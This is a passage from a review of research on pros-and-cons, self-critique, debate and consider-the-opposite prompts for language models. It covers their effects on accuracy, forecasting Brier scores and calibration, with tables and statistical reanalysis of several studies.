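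The extra computation was considerable. Even in a smaller setup that pooled reasons from only two small models, GPT-4o mini read about 12,000 tokens per claim for a two-layer map. Much of this was repetition, because the system sent each reason for scoring in a separate prompt, and a better implementation could remove it. But one direct answer takes a tiny fraction of the computation, and Ng and colleagues didn't test whether GPT-4o mini would have done as well by answering several times and taking a vote.

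They compared their method with debates in which two small models argued and GPT-4o mini judged. In six of nine comparisons, the one-layer version beat every debate arrangement. The debates' accuracy also depended heavily on which model spoke first and which side each one took. With Llama and Phi-3 on the TruthfulQA claims, it ranged from 59.4% to 84.2%.

### One model as proposer and critic

Most people who ask a chatbot for pros and cons use only one model, so it has to criticize its own answer. *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) included a test of this kind of self-criticism on much newer models. Its method normally uses two models, a prover and a verifier. The prover gives an answer supported by three to five short claims, and the verifier accepts the answer, rejects it or challenges the weakest claim. The prover may change its answer in response.

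In the single-model version, Claude Sonnet 4.6 played both prover and verifier within one response. At first it accepted every answer it proposed. The researchers then required it to raise at least one challenge, and the table shows the results on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. An answer counts as "kept" if the verifier accepted it and the prover never changed it.

| Setup with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as prover | Overall accuracy | Accuracy of kept answers | Accuracy of the rest | Calls per question |
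|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model as verifier | 78.8% | 83.9% | 70.3% | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as verifier | 76.8% | 84.2% | 52.2% | about 3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, at least one challenge | 79.8% | 89.9% | 60.9% | about 6 |

Using Haiku as a separate verifier hardly changed overall accuracy, but Haiku was much better than Sonnet at finding doubtful answers, despite being the smaller model. When Sonnet checked its own answers, the ones it kept were 13.6 points more accurate than the rest. With Haiku as the verifier, the gap was 32 points without a required challenge and 29 with one. Sonnet seems to have been lenient with claims it had just written.

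*RiddleBench* (2025) tests this more directly. QwQ 32B, a reasoning model, had to judge flawed solutions to puzzles. It recognized the flaws 44.1% of the time when another model had written the solution, but only 17.3% of the time when the solution was its own. A model that lists cons of its own proposal may well have the same difficulty.

The baseline, a majority vote over eight ordinary attempts by Sonnet, was right 83.3% of the time. It got nine more questions right than the single-model version, but used eight calls instead of one. With only 198 questions, the difference could also be partly luck. Sedoc and colleagues don't report how accurate Sonnet's plain answers were, so we can't tell from their results whether playing both parts helped or hurt it.

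GPT-5.4 scored 72.7% when answering directly and 77.8% with a smaller version of itself as verifier. With the verifier, it answered ten more questions correctly but used about three times as many calls. In a separate test with extended thinking and eight attempts, it scored 94.9%. Sedoc and colleagues warn that the runs aren't directly comparable, but 72.7% looks like a low baseline for a model that can do so much better with extended thinking.

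A separate critic needs to know enough about the subject. When Haiku verified Sonnet's answers on Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set of expert questions, the kept answers were right 15.2% of the time, while the others were right 22.3% of the time. Sedoc and colleagues think Haiku challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it couldn't evaluate.

### Critical questions

A prompt can give the critic a checklist instead of asking for cons in general. In argumentation theory, critical questions are standard tests of an argument, such as whether a cited expert is really an expert on the subject. *Critical-Questions-of-Thought* (Castagna, Sassoon and Parsons, 2024) applies such questions to a model's reasoning. The model first plans its reasoning, with premises and conclusions but no final answer. It then checks the plan against eight questions, including whether evidence or accepted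 facts support the premises and whether the conclusion follows from them.

If at least seven of the eight answers are positive, the model uses the plan to write its final answer. Otherwise it starts again with a new plan. After five failures, a plan needs only five positive answers to pass, and after ten, the model uses its latest plan regardless.

Castagna and colleagues tested five models from 2024 on 20 reasoning questions and 20 mathematics questions. GPT-4o graded the answers from 1 to 10. The critical questions raised scores by about 5% on average over both plain answers and chain of thought. On the reasoning questions, GPT-4o's own average rose from 8.3 to 8.45 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 8.6 to 8.95. Across 20 questions, Claude's gain totals seven points, which could come from a single answer rising from 3 to 10.

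The grading also wasn't fully automatic. The researchers had GPT-4o grade each answer repeatedly until it had given the same score three times, and they sometimes added instructions when they thought it had marked an answer down for being too long or had misread the reference solution. They had sensible reasons for this, but their expectations could have affected the scores.

To see whether the critical questions mattered, they also had two of the models plan and answer without checking the plan. Llama 3.1 70B's average mathematics score was 8.95 with a plain prompt, 9.25 with a plan, and 9.55 with the plan and the questions. Across both models and both subjects, planning alone produced a little under half of the gain. The rest came from the checking stage, which also allowed up to nine more attempts at a plan. A fair comparison would give the model the same number of attempts without the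 critical questions.

Castagna and colleagues noticed that the procedure only led models to answers they would sometimes have given anyway. It made the correct answer more likely if the model could already produce it. Self-consistency works in much the same way without a checklist, which is another reason to compare the two methods.

The eight questions may also be too general. *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* (2025) tests whether models can write useful critical questions about a particular text, and its instructions rule out questions that would apply to many texts. Asking whether the premises have support wouldn't count as useful by that standard. A specific question about the washing machine, such as whether the 180-dollar quote includes the pump, would be more likely to expose a mistake.

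*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) describes a way to write such questions automatically. A judge model matches an argument to one of 13 common patterns, such as an appeal to expert opinion or to consequences, and rewrites the standard questions for that pattern to refer to the people and stakes in the case. The questions are meant to test whether a model's moral reasoning holds up to scrutiny, not to make its answers more accurate. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether critical questions improve accuracy in the strongest models of 2026.

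## Forecasting tests of pros-and-cons prompts

Forecasting questions are a useful test of pros-and-cons prompts because a model can't have memorized the answers if the events happen after its training data ends. It has to estimate a probability, which researchers can score once they know the outcome. Forecasting questions are also closer to real decisions than exam questions are, since there are often good reasons on both sides.

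### Thirty-eight prompts on 100 questions

The most direct test is *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025), which compared 37 prompts with a control prompt that only asked for a probability between 0% and 100%. Each differed from the control by a few sentences. Some came from research on language models and others from research on human forecasters. One told the model to take a deep breath, and another promised it a tip for a perfect forecast.

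The first study tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, all from 2024. Its 100 yes-or-no questions came from *ForecastBench* (2024), a regularly updated forecasting benchmark, and covered politics, economics, weather, technology and popular culture. The answers became known in December 2024, months after the models' training data ended.

The Pros and Cons prompt instructed the model to list reasons the outcome was likely or unlikely before giving its forecast. It gave no instructions for rating or combining the reasons, so it tests only the effect of listing them before making an overall judgement.

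For each question and language model, the researchers subtracted the control's Brier score from the prompt's score, so a negative difference is an improvement. They planned two analyses in advance. The main one used a statistical model that allowed for variation between questions and between language models. The simpler one averaged the score differences as if every forecast were independent. The table shows the results for nine of the prompts.

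| Prompt | What the model had to do | Main analysis | Simpler analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency-Based Reasoning | Say how often the event would occur in 100 similar cases | −0.014 | −0.019 |
| Base Rate First | Start from how often similar events have happened | −0.011 | −0.016 |
| Chain of Thought | Reason step by step | −0.011 | −0.016 |
| Pros and Cons | List reasons on both sides | −0.009 | −0.014 |
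| Premortem | Imagine the event happened, then that it didn't, and explain each | −0.008 | −0.013 |
| Simulated Debate | Write a three-turn debate and analyze it | −0.003 | −0.008 |
| Simulated Dialogue | Write a discussion between a believer and a doubter | +0.009 | +0.004 |
| Bayesian Reasoning | Start with a probability and update it for each piece of information | +0.030 | +0.025 |
| Propose-Evaluate-Select | Write five candidate answers, assess each one and pick the best | +0.033 | +0.028 |

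Pros and Cons ranked fifth of the 37 prompts, but its effect was not statistically significant in either analysis. Its z-score (the estimate divided by its standard error) was −1.62 in the main analysis. Its p-value (the chance of a difference at least this large if the prompt had no effect) was 0.77 after a correction for testing many prompts. Without that correction, about two of 37 useless prompts would pass the usual 5% threshold by luck.

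However, the published p-value of 0.77 seems to come from applying the correction twice. A z-score of −1.62 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.10, and correcting once gives 0.39, which the paper lists as the uncorrected value. The result isn't significant at any of these values. In the simpler analysis, the p-value was 0.016 before correction and 0.086 after.

The main difference between the two analyses is that the simpler one makes almost every prompt look about 0.005 better. The order of the prompts hardly changes, and the standard errors are nearly the same. The choice of analysis therefore partly determines whether Pros and Cons beats the control, but has little effect on how it compares with the other prompts.

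### What the interval rules out

The estimate and its z-score give an approximate range for the prompt's true effect. The standard error is 0.009 / 1.62, or about 0.0055. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors (about 0.011) on either side of the estimate, from −0.020 to +0.002.

For questions and models like these, this makes both a large improvement and noticeable harm from the prompt unlikely. The prompt could still have no effect or produce a useful gain. The four models' average Brier scores were between 0.208 and 0.227, so an improvement of 0.020 would be about 9%, and the estimate of 0.009 would be about 4%.

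Schoenegger and colleagues conclude that prompts have a "minimal to nonexistent effect" on forecasting. These figures don't justify so strong a conclusion, because 100 questions are too few to distinguish a 4% gain from none. An 80% chance of detecting a true improvement of 0.009 would require a standard error of about 0.0032, and therefore roughly three times as many questions.

Even if the improvement is real, listing pros and cons may not have caused it. Chain of thought did slightly better without requiring reasons on both sides, so the gain could come from any kind of written reasoning. Merely repeating the question before answering had an estimated effect of −0.006. All 37 prompts also shared the same control forecasts, so if those forecasts were slightly worse by chance, every prompt would have looked better.

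### The prompts that made forecasts worse

Only the Propose-Evaluate-Select and Bayesian Reasoning prompts had significant effects in the main analysis, and both made the forecasts worse. Their harm was about three times the estimated benefit of Pros and Cons. Both prompts resemble parts of a pros-and-cons protocol. Propose-Evaluate-Select makes the model assess the strengths and weaknesses of several answers, and Bayesian Reasoning is a loose version of multiplying odds.

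Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the models imitated Bayesian updating without really doing it, and that proposing and judging several forecasts in one response confused them. They didn't test either explanation, but their published averages give some clues. For a forecast p and an outcome o, which is 0 or 1, the Brier score can be rewritten as

(p − o)² = 0.25 + (p − 0.5)² − 2(p − 0.5)(o − 0.5).

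The middle term penalizes boldness more as the forecast moves away from 50%. The last term lowers the score if the forecast moved in the right direction and raises it if it moved in the wrong one. Bold forecasts therefore improve the average score only if they are right often enough.

The average of the middle term, calculated from the mean and standard deviation of each prompt's forecasts, was about 0.036 for the control and 0.063 for Bayesian Reasoning. This increase of 0.027 is close to the 0.025 by which the Brier score worsened in the simpler analysis. The Bayesian prompt seems to have made forecasts more extreme without helping the models tell which events would happen. This would be consistent with models treating overlapping evidence as independent and so counting it twice.

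Chain of thought raised the boldness penalty by 0.017 but still improved the Brier score, so its bolder forecasts were usually in the right direction. Propose-Evaluate-Select raised the penalty by 0.015 and worsened the score by 0.028, more than the penalty alone explains, so its forecasts must also have matched the outcomes less well than the control's did. This is possibly because the model had to choose one of five candidates instead of averaging them, but the study didn't test this.

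Forecasts made with the Pros and Cons prompt were only slightly bolder than the control forecasts, averaging 15.2 percentage points from 50% compared with 13.4. In the Palta experiment, models moved their ratings toward the middle after reading one supplied argument for each side. The results may differ because the forecasting models wrote their own lists and could make one side longer or more convincing.

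### Weak signs of benefit from base rates

The two best prompts, Frequency-Based Reasoning and Base Rate First, told the model to consider base rates, which are how often events of a given kind happen. In the simpler analysis, both remained significant after correction (p = 0.022 and p = 0.036), as did Step-Back, which had the model state a general principle before answering. None of the three was significant in the main analysis.

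A prompt that asked the model to estimate several base rates and weight them by how informative they were had an estimated effect of only −0.004, although there is good reason to expect base rates to help. A list of pros and cons about whether a company will go bankrupt this month can easily include five vivid signs of trouble and omit that very few companies go bankrupt in any given month.

The second study also gives reason for doubt. Combining the two base-rate prompts produced an estimated effect of −0.004, smaller than either prompt produced alone. Combining Base Rate First with chain of thought had no effect. We would expect these results if the best prompts in the first study did well partly by chance. Since the second study reused the same 100 questions, it can't show whether the apparent benefit would carry over to new ones.

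### Listing and rating reasons in seven steps

The second study tested 18 longer prompts against the control. Some combined the more promising prompts from the first study, some were written by OpenAI's and Anthropic's automatic prompt-writing tools, and others came from earlier forecasting research. The researchers added two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini, to the original four models.

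One of the prompts from earlier research is close to a full pros-and-cons protocol. It has seven steps:

1. Rephrase and expand the question.
2. Give a few reasons why the answer might be no, and rate the strength of each.
3. Do the same for yes.
4. Aggregate these considerations, thinking like a "superforecaster", which is a person with an exceptional forecasting record.
5. Give an initial probability.
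6. Check whether it is too confident or not confident enough, and consider anything missed, such as the base rate.
7. Give a final probability.

Its estimated effect was +0.004, slightly worse than the control but far from significant (standard error about 0.0055, 95% interval about −0.007 to +0.015). In the simpler analysis, the estimate was −0.004, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain.

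| Prompt in the second study | How it treats reasons | Main analysis |
|---|---|---|
| All Human | Lists pros and cons, and adds base rates, imagined scenarios and a premortem | −0.009 |
| Four-step prompt | Lists reasons for no and for yes, then combines them | +0.003 |
| Seven-step prompt | Also rates the reasons and checks confidence | +0.004 |
| Anthropic's prompt improver | Argues for high and low probabilities and scores each factor from 1 to 10 | +0.006 |
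| Conditional odds | Revises the odds under two or three imagined conditions | +0.023 |

Only the last of these had a significant effect, and it was harmful, even though an expert human forecaster had written the prompt. The three prompts that clearly did harm across the two studies all required the model to make several intermediate forecasts. But other prompts that required intermediate probabilities, such as one that split the forecast into time periods, did no clear harm, so that requirement can't fully explain the harm.

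There is also too little evidence to conclude that rating reasons makes a simple list worse. The estimate for the seven-step prompt is 0.013 higher than the one for Pros and Cons, but the margin of error on this difference is about 0.015, and the two studies used different sets of models.

The seven-step prompt was also at a disadvantage. Its original version came with news summaries, and the model had to use "the information provided" when giving reasons, but the researchers supplied only the question. They also moved the question to the end of every prompt, though the first step still referred to "the above question". Capable models can probably work out what this means, but the prompt differed slightly from the one earlier researchers had used.

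Schoenegger and colleagues report that the results were largely the same for the reasoning models. But with at most 100 questions per model, the margin of error for a single model would be nearly 0.03, so the study could easily have missed a benefit or harm specific to o1.

### Questions that leave little to weigh

The models had no access to news or a search engine, and their training data ended between October 2023 and July 2024, so they forecast events in December 2024 with information that was 5 to 14 months old. One question was whether the 90-day average of a US interest rate would be higher on December 15 than on December 8. A 90-day average changes slowly, so anyone who can look up recent rates can answer this fairly confidently. Without recent figures, a model can list reasons on both sides but can't determine which ones apply.

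Other questions were close to coin flips even for people who follow the news, such as whether a French airport would be warmer on December 15 than a week earlier. Some were easy, because it takes very little reasoning to doubt that, for example, Ukraine would regain Crimea before the end of the year. A list of pros and cons can do little to improve forecasts on either kind of question.

A list might help more with a forecast about the next year or two, where a model can know many relevant facts and still overlook some. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that a short prompt doesn't turn poorly informed models from 2024 into good forecasters, but weaker evidence about well-informed models, and weaker still about the strongest models of late 2026. Brier scores also measure each forecast separately, so they don't show whether forecasts of related events are consistent with one another,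 which is the problem that *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) addresses.

### Where the seven-step prompt came from

The seven-step prompt became popular because it was part of a successful system. In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a system that searched for news, summarized it, had models reason about it and averaged six forecasts. It scored 0.179 on 914 questions, fairly close to the 0.149 that combined forecasts on prediction websites scored. The researchers wrote 15 reasoning prompts and chose the seven-step one because it scored best on a separate set of questions. ForecastBench later adapted it as a standard prompt.

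They also measured how much the main parts of the system contributed by removing them.

| System | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Full system | 0.179 |
| Without the specially trained model | 0.186 |
| Without the trained model or news search | 0.206 |
| Best single model with a plain prompt and no search | 0.208 |

The news search accounted for 0.020 of the total improvement of 0.029, and the training for 0.007. That leaves 0.002 for the reasoning prompts, part of which may have come from averaging several forecasts. Halawi and colleagues describe the prompt's contribution as fairly minor.

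The order in which the parts were removed could affect these figures. A prompt that helps a model weigh evidence may be more useful when the model has news to weigh, but the search wasn't tested with a plain prompt. The seven-step prompt also helped produce the examples used to train the special model, so some of the benefit from training may come from the prompt. Still, the system's overall score isn't evidence that the prompt works.

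The same paper tested 14 models without news, using both a plain prompt and the four-step prompt that lists reasons for no and for yes. The four-step prompt was better for seven models, worse for six and tied for one. The average Brier score improved from 0.247 to 0.243, but this was entirely due to Llama 2 7B, which improved from a very poor 0.353 to 0.264. Without that model, the four-step prompt was slightly worse on average. The more accurate models' scores barely changed. For example, the best version of GPT-4 scored 0.208 with the plain prompt and 0.209 with the four-step prompt.

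In *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025) used the seven-step prompt again when they trained a small model, Phi-4, to forecast. The model wrote two forecasts with reasoning for each of thousands of past questions, and the training favored the one closer to the outcome. On 2,300 new questions, this lowered its Brier score from 0.221 to 0.200. A copy whose training favored a random forecast from each pair scored 0.214.

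All three versions of Phi-4 used the seven-step prompt, so the prompt can't explain the differences between them. Turtel and colleagues also trained a small DeepSeek reasoning model with a simple prompt that didn't require a list of reasons. Its score improved from 0.212 to 0.197, so the training also worked without the seven-step prompt.

Other successful forecasting systems have also relied mainly on better information and training. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes search as arguably the most important component of a good forecasting system. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) made an 8-billion-parameter model competitive with much larger ones by giving it relevant news and training it on about 52,000 questions written from news articles.

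### A record of evidence for and against

The closest test on newer models is in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026). In Murphy's system, a model can search for information over up to ten steps before it gives a probability. At each step, it updates a short record of its current probability, its confidence, the main evidence for and against, and any open questions. Murphy compared this with the same system without the record on about 400 questions, averaging five attempts at each.

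He measured accuracy with the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √B), where B is the average Brier score. Higher is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 50. For example, a rise from 70 to 73 corresponds to a drop in the average Brier score from 0.090 to 0.073.

The record raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score by 3.0 points, from 70.2, and Gemini 3 Flash's by 2.0 points, from 70.3. Both gains were statistically clear. But GPT-5.4's score fell by 0.4 points, from 71.2, with a 95% interval for the change from −0.86 to just above zero.

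Almost all the benefit came from questions taken from prediction markets, where people bet on future events. The model could see the market's current probability for these questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78.9 on them without the record and 84.2 with it. Repeating the market's probability would have scored 81.5, so the model did better than the market only when it had the record. On questions about economic data, stock prices and similar series, the gain was only 0.7 points.

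Murphy doesn't know why the record helped some models and not others. It may mainly have made the forecasts steadier. The typical spread of Gemini 3.1 Pro's forecasts across repeated attempts at the same market question fell from 9.4 percentage points to 3.0, and Flash's fell by a similar amount, but GPT-5.4's rose slightly. The record may also have led to better searches. Because the record also contains a probability and open questions, the experiment doesn't show what listing the evidence for and against contributed by itself.

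Murphy also tried a more formal version of Bayesian updating, in which the model estimated the likelihoods that Bayes' theorem requires. This was less accurate than letting the model revise its probability by overall judgement. Schoenegger and colleagues found a similar result using older models without search.

Newer models without search don't seem to gain much from changes to the prompt either. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) had models predict the results of economics experiments from the researchers' published plans. Vivalt also tried a prompt based on similar past studies and one that combined several scenarios, but no prompt systematically improved accuracy across models. The choice of model mattered more. On the 21 most recent papers, the average squared error was 0.030 for GPT-5.1 and 0.021 for GPT-6 Astra.

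Nobody appears to have published a forecasting test that compares a simple pros-and-cons prompt with a control prompt on the strongest models of late 2026.

### Models that read one another's reasons

A model can also get reasons from other models. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025) tested this with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 202 questions from a forecasting tournament. Three models first made separate forecasts. Each then read the other two models' forecasts and reasoning and could revise its own forecast. The study compared the group's median forecast before and after this exchange.

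The first prompt already asked each model to describe one scenario where the answer would be no and another where it would be yes, so the experiment tests whether other models' reasons add anything once a model has considered both sides.

| Group | Background information | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models | Same for all | 0.162 | 0.153 |
| Three different models | Different for each | 0.153 | 0.145 |
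| Three copies of one model | Same for all | 0.171 | 0.177 |
| Three copies of one model | Different for each | 0.169 | 0.170 |

Only the improvement in the first row was statistically significant (p = 0.014). The researchers ran four such comparisons without correcting for multiple testing, and a simple correction would raise the p-value to about 0.06. The nearly equal gain in the second row makes luck a less likely explanation, although the two results aren't independent because they used the same questions and models.

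Copies of the same model did not improve, which fits Sedoc and colleagues' finding that Claude Sonnet was lenient with its own answers. Copies of one model probably know the same things and make the same mistakes, so their reasons may add little.

However, the models received one another's probabilities as well as their reasons. A model with an uncertain answer might improve just by moving toward the others' probabilities. Repeating the experiment with only the probabilities shared would show how much the reasons contributed.

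Surprisingly, the background information, which the researchers extracted from comments on the tournament website, didn't make the first forecasts significantly more accurate. The information may not have been very useful, in which case the models had few important facts to exchange.

### More reasoning without a fixed structure

Users can often choose how much a reasoning model thinks before it answers. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues tested how the amount of thinking affects predictions in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026). They collected 288 ideas for changing machine-learning programs, such as adding a second model and averaging the two models' predictions. They ran the experiments and had five language models predict each new score from the task, the existing program and the proposed change.

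The main measure of accuracy was R-squared, which here is the share of the variation in a model's predictions that the actual results explain. It is 1 if the predictions plotted against the results fall exactly on a straight line, and 0 if the two are unrelated. The table compares the lowest and highest reasoning settings for the three strongest models.

| Model | Lowest setting | Highest setting |
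|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.28 | 0.38 |

The gain was clearly above zero for GPT-6 Astra and nearly so for Opus 5.5. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 were much less accurate and hardly changed with more reasoning. More reasoning may help only when a model has enough knowledge of the subject to use the extra reasoning well.

The difference for Opus 5.5 is large enough to be useful. Under a simple statistical model that Bansal and colleagues describe, choosing the idea with the highest prediction achieves, on average, a fraction √R² of the improvement over the average idea that choosing the best idea would. For Opus 5.5, this fraction would rise from about 59% to 70%.

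Even at the highest reasoning setting, all five models underestimated the size of large changes. R-squared doesn't penalize this, because predictions that are consistently half the correct size can still correlate perfectly with the results.

The experiment's results are another reason to let the model reason as much with the control prompt as with the pros-and-cons prompt. However, the experiment didn't involve a pros-and-cons prompt, and predicting a program's score is different from predicting an election.

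## Whether contrary reasons or longer thinking correct overconfidence

A pros-and-cons prompt directs the model to look for reasons why its answer might be wrong, and it also makes the model write more before stating its confidence. If the model becomes less overconfident, either change could be the cause. Researchers have studied the two separately and found mixed results for both.

### Calibration and discrimination

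Most of these studies measure the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort a model's answers into bins by stated confidence, such as 80% to 90%, and find the gap between the average confidence in each bin and the share of answers that are right. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

ECE = Σ (nₘ/n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|,

where nₘ is the number of answers in bin m and n is the total number. Lower is better, and 0 is perfect.

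Suppose an agent attempts 100 programming tasks. It states 90% confidence on 60 of them and succeeds on 30, and it states 60% on the other 40 and succeeds on 10. The gaps between stated confidence and success rate are 40 and 35 percentage points, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.40 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.38. If the agent subtracts 40 points from every estimate, the ECE falls to 0.02, although the estimates are no better at distinguishing the tasks it got right from the ones it got wrong.

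Telling right answers from wrong ones is called discrimination. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. In the example, AUROC is 0.625 both before and after the subtraction. Someone with time to check only a few of the agent's tasks needs good discrimination, because lowering the average confidence doesn't help them choose which tasks to check.

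Calibration can also improve without a new prompt. Platt scaling fits a curve that converts stated confidence into a probability, using past answers known to be right or wrong. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) reports that corrections of this kind cut the ECE of one confidence measure from 0.18 to as little as 0.07. Platt scaling left the measure's AUROC at 0.73, because a curve that always rises can't change how the answers rank by confidence. If a prompt improves only the ECE, Platt scaling is therefore an alternative that takes little compute.

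### Telling a reviewer to find bugs

The clearest test of contrary reasons on recent models is *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, February 2026). Coding agents attempted 100 software tasks that required changes to about four files on average. A second agent, running on the same model, then read each finished patch and estimated the probability that it was correct. The second agent could explore the code but not run the tests.

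The standard prompt told the agent to review the patch. The adversarial prompt told it to look for problems such as edge cases and gaps before estimating the probability of success. The table shows the change from the standard prompt to the adversarial one.

| Model | Tasks solved | Average overestimate | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 39 → 26 points | 0.42 → 0.30 | 0.40 → 0.31 | 0.58 → 0.55 |
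| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 55 → 40 points | 0.66 → 0.53 | 0.65 → 0.51 | 0.51 → 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 34 → 20 points | 0.37 → 0.24 | 0.36 → 0.26 | 0.55 → 0.64 |

Calibration improved for all three models, but discrimination between working and failed patches improved only for Claude and Gemini. GPT lowered its estimates almost equally for patches that worked (11 points) and patches that failed (12 points). A useful search for bugs should lower estimates more for failed patches, as it did for Claude (16 points versus 8) and Gemini (18 versus 5). With only 100 tasks, though, neither of these differences was statistically significant (p = 0.09 for Claude and 0.18 for Gemini).

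For GPT, Platt scaling of the standard estimates gave an ECE of 0.01, far better than the bug search. But the estimates only weakly separated successes from failures (AUROC 0.58), so after scaling they would mostly be close to 35%, the overall success rate.

The agents were still badly overconfident after looking for bugs. An agent that answered 50% every time would have had a Brier score of 0.25, better than any of the three.

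One pair of reviews shows how the method is meant to work. A patch tried to make a search identifier available by adding a field to a list. The standard reviewer thought this sensible and gave the patch an 85% chance of success. The reviewer looking for bugs noticed that another part of the program would still omit the field from its output, and gave it 25%. The patch failed. For another patch that failed, the bug search found only "minor concerns" and the estimate was still 85%. Telling a model to find objections doesn't help much if it finds only weak ones, which was also a problem for Koriat's volunteers.

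The bug search cost $0.52 per task and took 23.4 steps, compared with $0.23 and 12.7 steps for the standard review. Paying another 29 cents to catch a faulty patch is probably worthwhile for many companies. But the adversarial reviewer spent almost twice as long examining the code, so some of the benefit may have come from the additional reading. A standard reviewer with the same number of steps would have been a fairer comparison.

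When Claude assessed half-finished work in the same study, its average estimate dropped to 37% and its ECE was 0.19, better than after the bug search. This low ECE means very little, because Claude's AUROC was 0.52, barely better than chance at predicting which attempts would succeed.

### Other tests of contrary reasons

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, tried a similar instruction on three sets of difficult questions. A reasoning model first answered a question. A fresh copy of the model then read the answer and the reasoning behind it. It gave a new confidence estimate but couldn't change the answer. A neutral request to reconsider increased the average ECE slightly. An instruction to find flaws generally reduced it, especially on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions.

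The models differed greatly from one another, which the average doesn't show. Looking for flaws made o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 less overconfident, but it made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more overconfident and almost doubled the number of its estimates between 90% and 95%. This probably isn't a fixed trait of Claude models, since Claude Opus 4.5 benefited from the bug search. But a prompt that works on one model needs to be tested again on the next. Mei and colleagues measured calibration but not discrimination, so the gains for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 may be mostly a general drop in confidence.

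Direct tests of a plain consider-the-opposite instruction are still hard to find in 2026. Michael and colleagues, who published their calibration study in May, cite the 1984 experiment on considering the opposite and suggest that prompts for self-criticism might help, but they didn't test any. Their age-at-death test gives another example of why lowering every confidence estimate is a poor remedy. Models were overconfident that their guesses were within one year (34.2% stated confidence against a true probability of 9.6%) but underconfident that they were within 20 years (80.5% against 92.0%).

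*Could you be wrong* comes closer to the original idea, since it prompts the model to re-examine an answer it has just given. This led models to identify errors and contrary evidence they hadn't mentioned. But the paper only gives examples of this and doesn't measure whether confidence became more accurate.

Tests of related prompts are not very encouraging. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) found that no prompting strategy consistently improved the calibration of small models on questions about medical images, though a prompt that requested several candidate answers was a partial exception. *A Calibrated Reflection Approach for Enhancing Confidence Estimation in LLMs* (2026) reported lower expected calibration error with reflection and debate prompts, but attributed the improvement to an unbalanced dataset and the model's tendency to predict certain labels too often.

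Reading opposing arguments can raise a model's confidence if it is defending one side. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, ran 60 debates between pairs drawn from ten models. After each of three speeches, each model privately stated its chance of winning. The average rose from 72.9% to 83.3%, although it should have been 50% because the two sides' chances must add up to 100%. When models debated copies of themselves, the average rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. Even when models were told their chance was exactly 50%, it rose from 50.0% to 57.1%.

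These models were predicting whether they would win, not whether their side was right, and their task was to rebut the opponent. A pros-and-cons prompt doesn't assign a side, but a model that has already given an answer may still treat the cons as points to rebut, which is a good reason to ask for the list first.

### Longer thinking

*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) makes the strongest case against longer thinking. The researchers took 300 statements from Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reports, in which many findings are labeled as having low, medium, high or very high confidence. They hid the labels and had models guess them. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 48.7% of the time when it could only reason, and 89.3% of the time when it could also search the web.

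These percentages measure how well a model guesses the experts' confidence, not how well it judges the chance that its own answers are right. The comparison with search may also be unfair. The reports are public and each statement ends with its label, so a search could have found that label instead of evidence about the climate.

The researchers then varied the number of tokens Gemini 2.5 Flash could use for thinking. Its accuracy was 41.7% with no thinking, peaked at 45.0% with limits of 64 to 192 tokens, fell to 35.7% at 768, and returned to 41.7% at the largest limit, 24,576. The early gain was only ten statements out of 300, which could easily be luck, but the later drop was nearly three times as large.

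Thinking also increased how much the model overstated the experts' confidence, from 6% without thinking to 21.3% with 384 tokens. On a second task, judging how strong the evidence is that various substances cause cancer, the overstatement grew from 15.6% to 35.6% with 320 tokens. Lacombe and colleagues conclude that longer reasoning consistently impairs calibration. That conclusion is broad for a test of one model at different thinking budgets, particularly since its accuracy partly recovered with the largest ones.

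Mei and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. On average, more reasoning improved both accuracy and calibration. On a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose by 10.8 points and the expected calibration error (ECE) fell by 5.5 points. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose only slightly, and the ECE rose by more than accuracy did. This makes sense, because SimpleQA mostly tests whether a model knows an obscure fact, and if it doesn't, longer reasoning gives it more opportunity to become confident in a guess.

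On questions that the models got wrong at every level of effort, ECE rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude from the lowest level to the highest. Since all the answers were wrong, ECE here equals the average confidence, so both models became more confident in their mistakes.

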